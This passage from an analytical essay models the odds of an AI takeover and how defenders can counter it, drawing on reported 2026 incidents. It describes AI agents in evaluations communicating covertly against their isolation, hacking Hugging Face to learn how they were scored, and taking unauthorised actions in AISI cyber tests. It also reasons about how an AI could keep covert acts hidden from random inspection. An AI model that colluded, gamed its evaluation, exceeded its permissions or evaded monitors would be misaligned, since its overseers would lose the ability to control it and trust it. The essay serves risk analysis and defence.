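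Success also varies with the target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. Results like these are good enough for an attacker who can choose among many targets, but not for one whose plan needs access to a particular system.

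### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, though they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them, so this was very different from an attempted takeover.

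The agents' choices were clearly not independent, since the agents came from one developer, faced the same evaluation and could read the same messages. Investigators cannot tell from the number that took part how strong these shared influences were. If 1,200 agents had each decided separately, with a 58% chance of joining, the total would nearly always have fallen between 650 and 750. With strong shared influences, the average across repeats might have been the same, but any one repeat could have produced 100 participants or 1,100. Investigators would need several repeats to tell these cases apart.

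Agents can also act alike without communicating. In a separate AISI exercise, seven models made 122 attempts on simulated networks. Four runs of one model independently arrived at the same technique, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This resembles what Carlsmith calls a correlation advantage, and cutting off a message board would not prevent it.

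The agents' secret came out too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Under Grimes's formula, a secret shared by hundreds of participants should be hard to keep for long, but these agents needed to keep theirs only until the attack had worked. Their shared activity later helped investigators examine how the agents had reasoned and collaborated, and estimate how many had joined.

Exposure can also lead people to improve their defences. In October 2026, AISI described the changes it had made to the security of its evaluations after models took unauthorised actions in its cyber tests, and the work that remained. A later attempt by similar agents would face different conditions, so the earlier success rate would no longer be a good guide.

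### One story, rescored

The same calculations apply to a simplified takeover story. An AI spends a year on 500 small secret acts, such as acquiring money and computing power. It then makes its decisive move, which has eight steps, all of which must succeed. In one version, each step has a single route with a 90% chance of success. In the other, each step has three independent routes, each with a 70% chance of success.

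| Final move | With no secret preparation | After 500 secret acts, each with a 0.1% discovery risk | After 500 secret acts, each with a 0.5% discovery risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps, one route each | 43% | 26% | 4% |
| Eight steps, three routes each | 80% | 49% | 7% |

The chance that all 500 acts stay hidden is 61% at the lower discovery risk and 8% at the higher one. Multiplying that chance by the chance that the final move works gives the scenario's overall chance of success. All the inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and different values could make the same scenario look nearly certain or nearly impossible.

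Of the inputs varied in the table, discovery risk matters most. Adding alternative routes almost doubles the chance of success, while raising the discovery risk from 0.1% to 0.5% cuts it by a factor of more than seven. Few people would be confident about which of those two risks is more realistic. An analyst who considers them equally likely should average the two resulting chances of staying hidden, which gives 34%. Using the average risk of 0.3% would give only 22%.

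Reducing the number of acts that must stay secret helps the AI almost as much as reducing the risk of each act by the same proportion. If people openly gave the AI most of what it needed, as in *AI 2027*, perhaps only 50 acts would have to stay hidden. Even at a 0.5% risk of discovery per act, the AI would then have a 78% chance of avoiding discovery, and a 63% chance of success if it had three routes per step. If people responded effectively to only half of their discoveries, there would be a 29% chance that all of the original 500 acts went ahead unhindered.

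The three routes also need to be independent. If all three always worked or failed together, each step would have a 70% chance, and the final move would succeed about 6% of the time instead of 80%. This drop is larger than any change in the table, though complete dependence is an extreme assumption.

Chaos lowers the odds of particular steps. Suppose one of the eight steps in the single-route version depends on how one person reacts, and no intelligence could do better than even odds on it. The final move's chance of success falls from 43% to 24%. Five such steps would leave a 3% chance even if everything else were certain to succeed. The AI would have good reason to avoid these steps, or to arrange them early enough to see the result before committing itself.

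This calculation doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, which involves no secret acts and no final move. Its probability depends on whether people recover influence as quickly as they hand it over. Someone who rejects the stylised story because the risk of discovery is high therefore has no reason to revise their estimate of how likely gradual disempowerment is.

### What defenders can do about each kind

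Defenders can stop a single-stroke strategy by breaking any essential step. In the version with three routes at each of eight steps, blocking one route at every step lowers the chance of success from 80% to 47%. Blocking all three routes at one step stops the plan entirely, with three blocked routes instead of eight. The best steps to target are those with the fewest alternatives, such as keeping the AI supplied with working computers and electricity after it has acted. Defenders can do this without guessing the rest of the plan, but they have to be right that the AI has no fourth route at that step.

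Unpredictability can also help defenders. An AI might learn the habits of the people who inspect its work, but it cannot predict a choice made with a good physical source of randomness that it can't observe or tamper with. Suppose inspectors closely examine 5% of an AI's actions, chosen at random, and recognise one in ten of the harmful actions they examine. Each harmful action then has a 0.5% chance of being discovered, and the chance that 500 of them all stay hidden is about 8%. If the AI could tell which actions the inspectors would examine, it could behave well on those and avoid the risk.

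False alarms limit how much such inspections can achieve. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and its monitoring wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff receive a thousand false alarms daily. They may miss a real one, or see it and do nothing. Spending on faster, more careful responses could therefore reduce the danger more than spending on additional monitoring.

Stopping one action in a cumulative strategy makes hardly any difference, so defenders have to lower the average gain from each action, as the Royal Navy did when it introduced convoys. The best opportunities are weaknesses that many actions share. If thousands of AI agents rely on the same flaw in a widely used program, one fix can defeat every attempt that depends on it.

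Someone also has to notice the total. Suppose ten companies normally have two unexplained incidents a month each, and this month all ten have three. A single company would see three or more by chance about one month in three, so none has much reason to worry. But the combined total is 30 instead of the usual 20, and chance alone would produce a total that high only about 2% of the time. By sharing their records, the companies could see a pattern that each would miss alone. If the gains are visible, as in gradual disempowerment, the same applies to measures of how much work and authority people have handed over to AI.

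Some defences help against one kind of plan and make another more likely to succeed. Dividing important work among several unrelated AI systems makes a single-stroke plan harder if the attacker needs to control all of them, but easier if any one would be enough. AI monitors could check far more actions than human inspectors can, which would make a secret plan more likely to be discovered, but they would also take over work that people may later be unable to do themselves.
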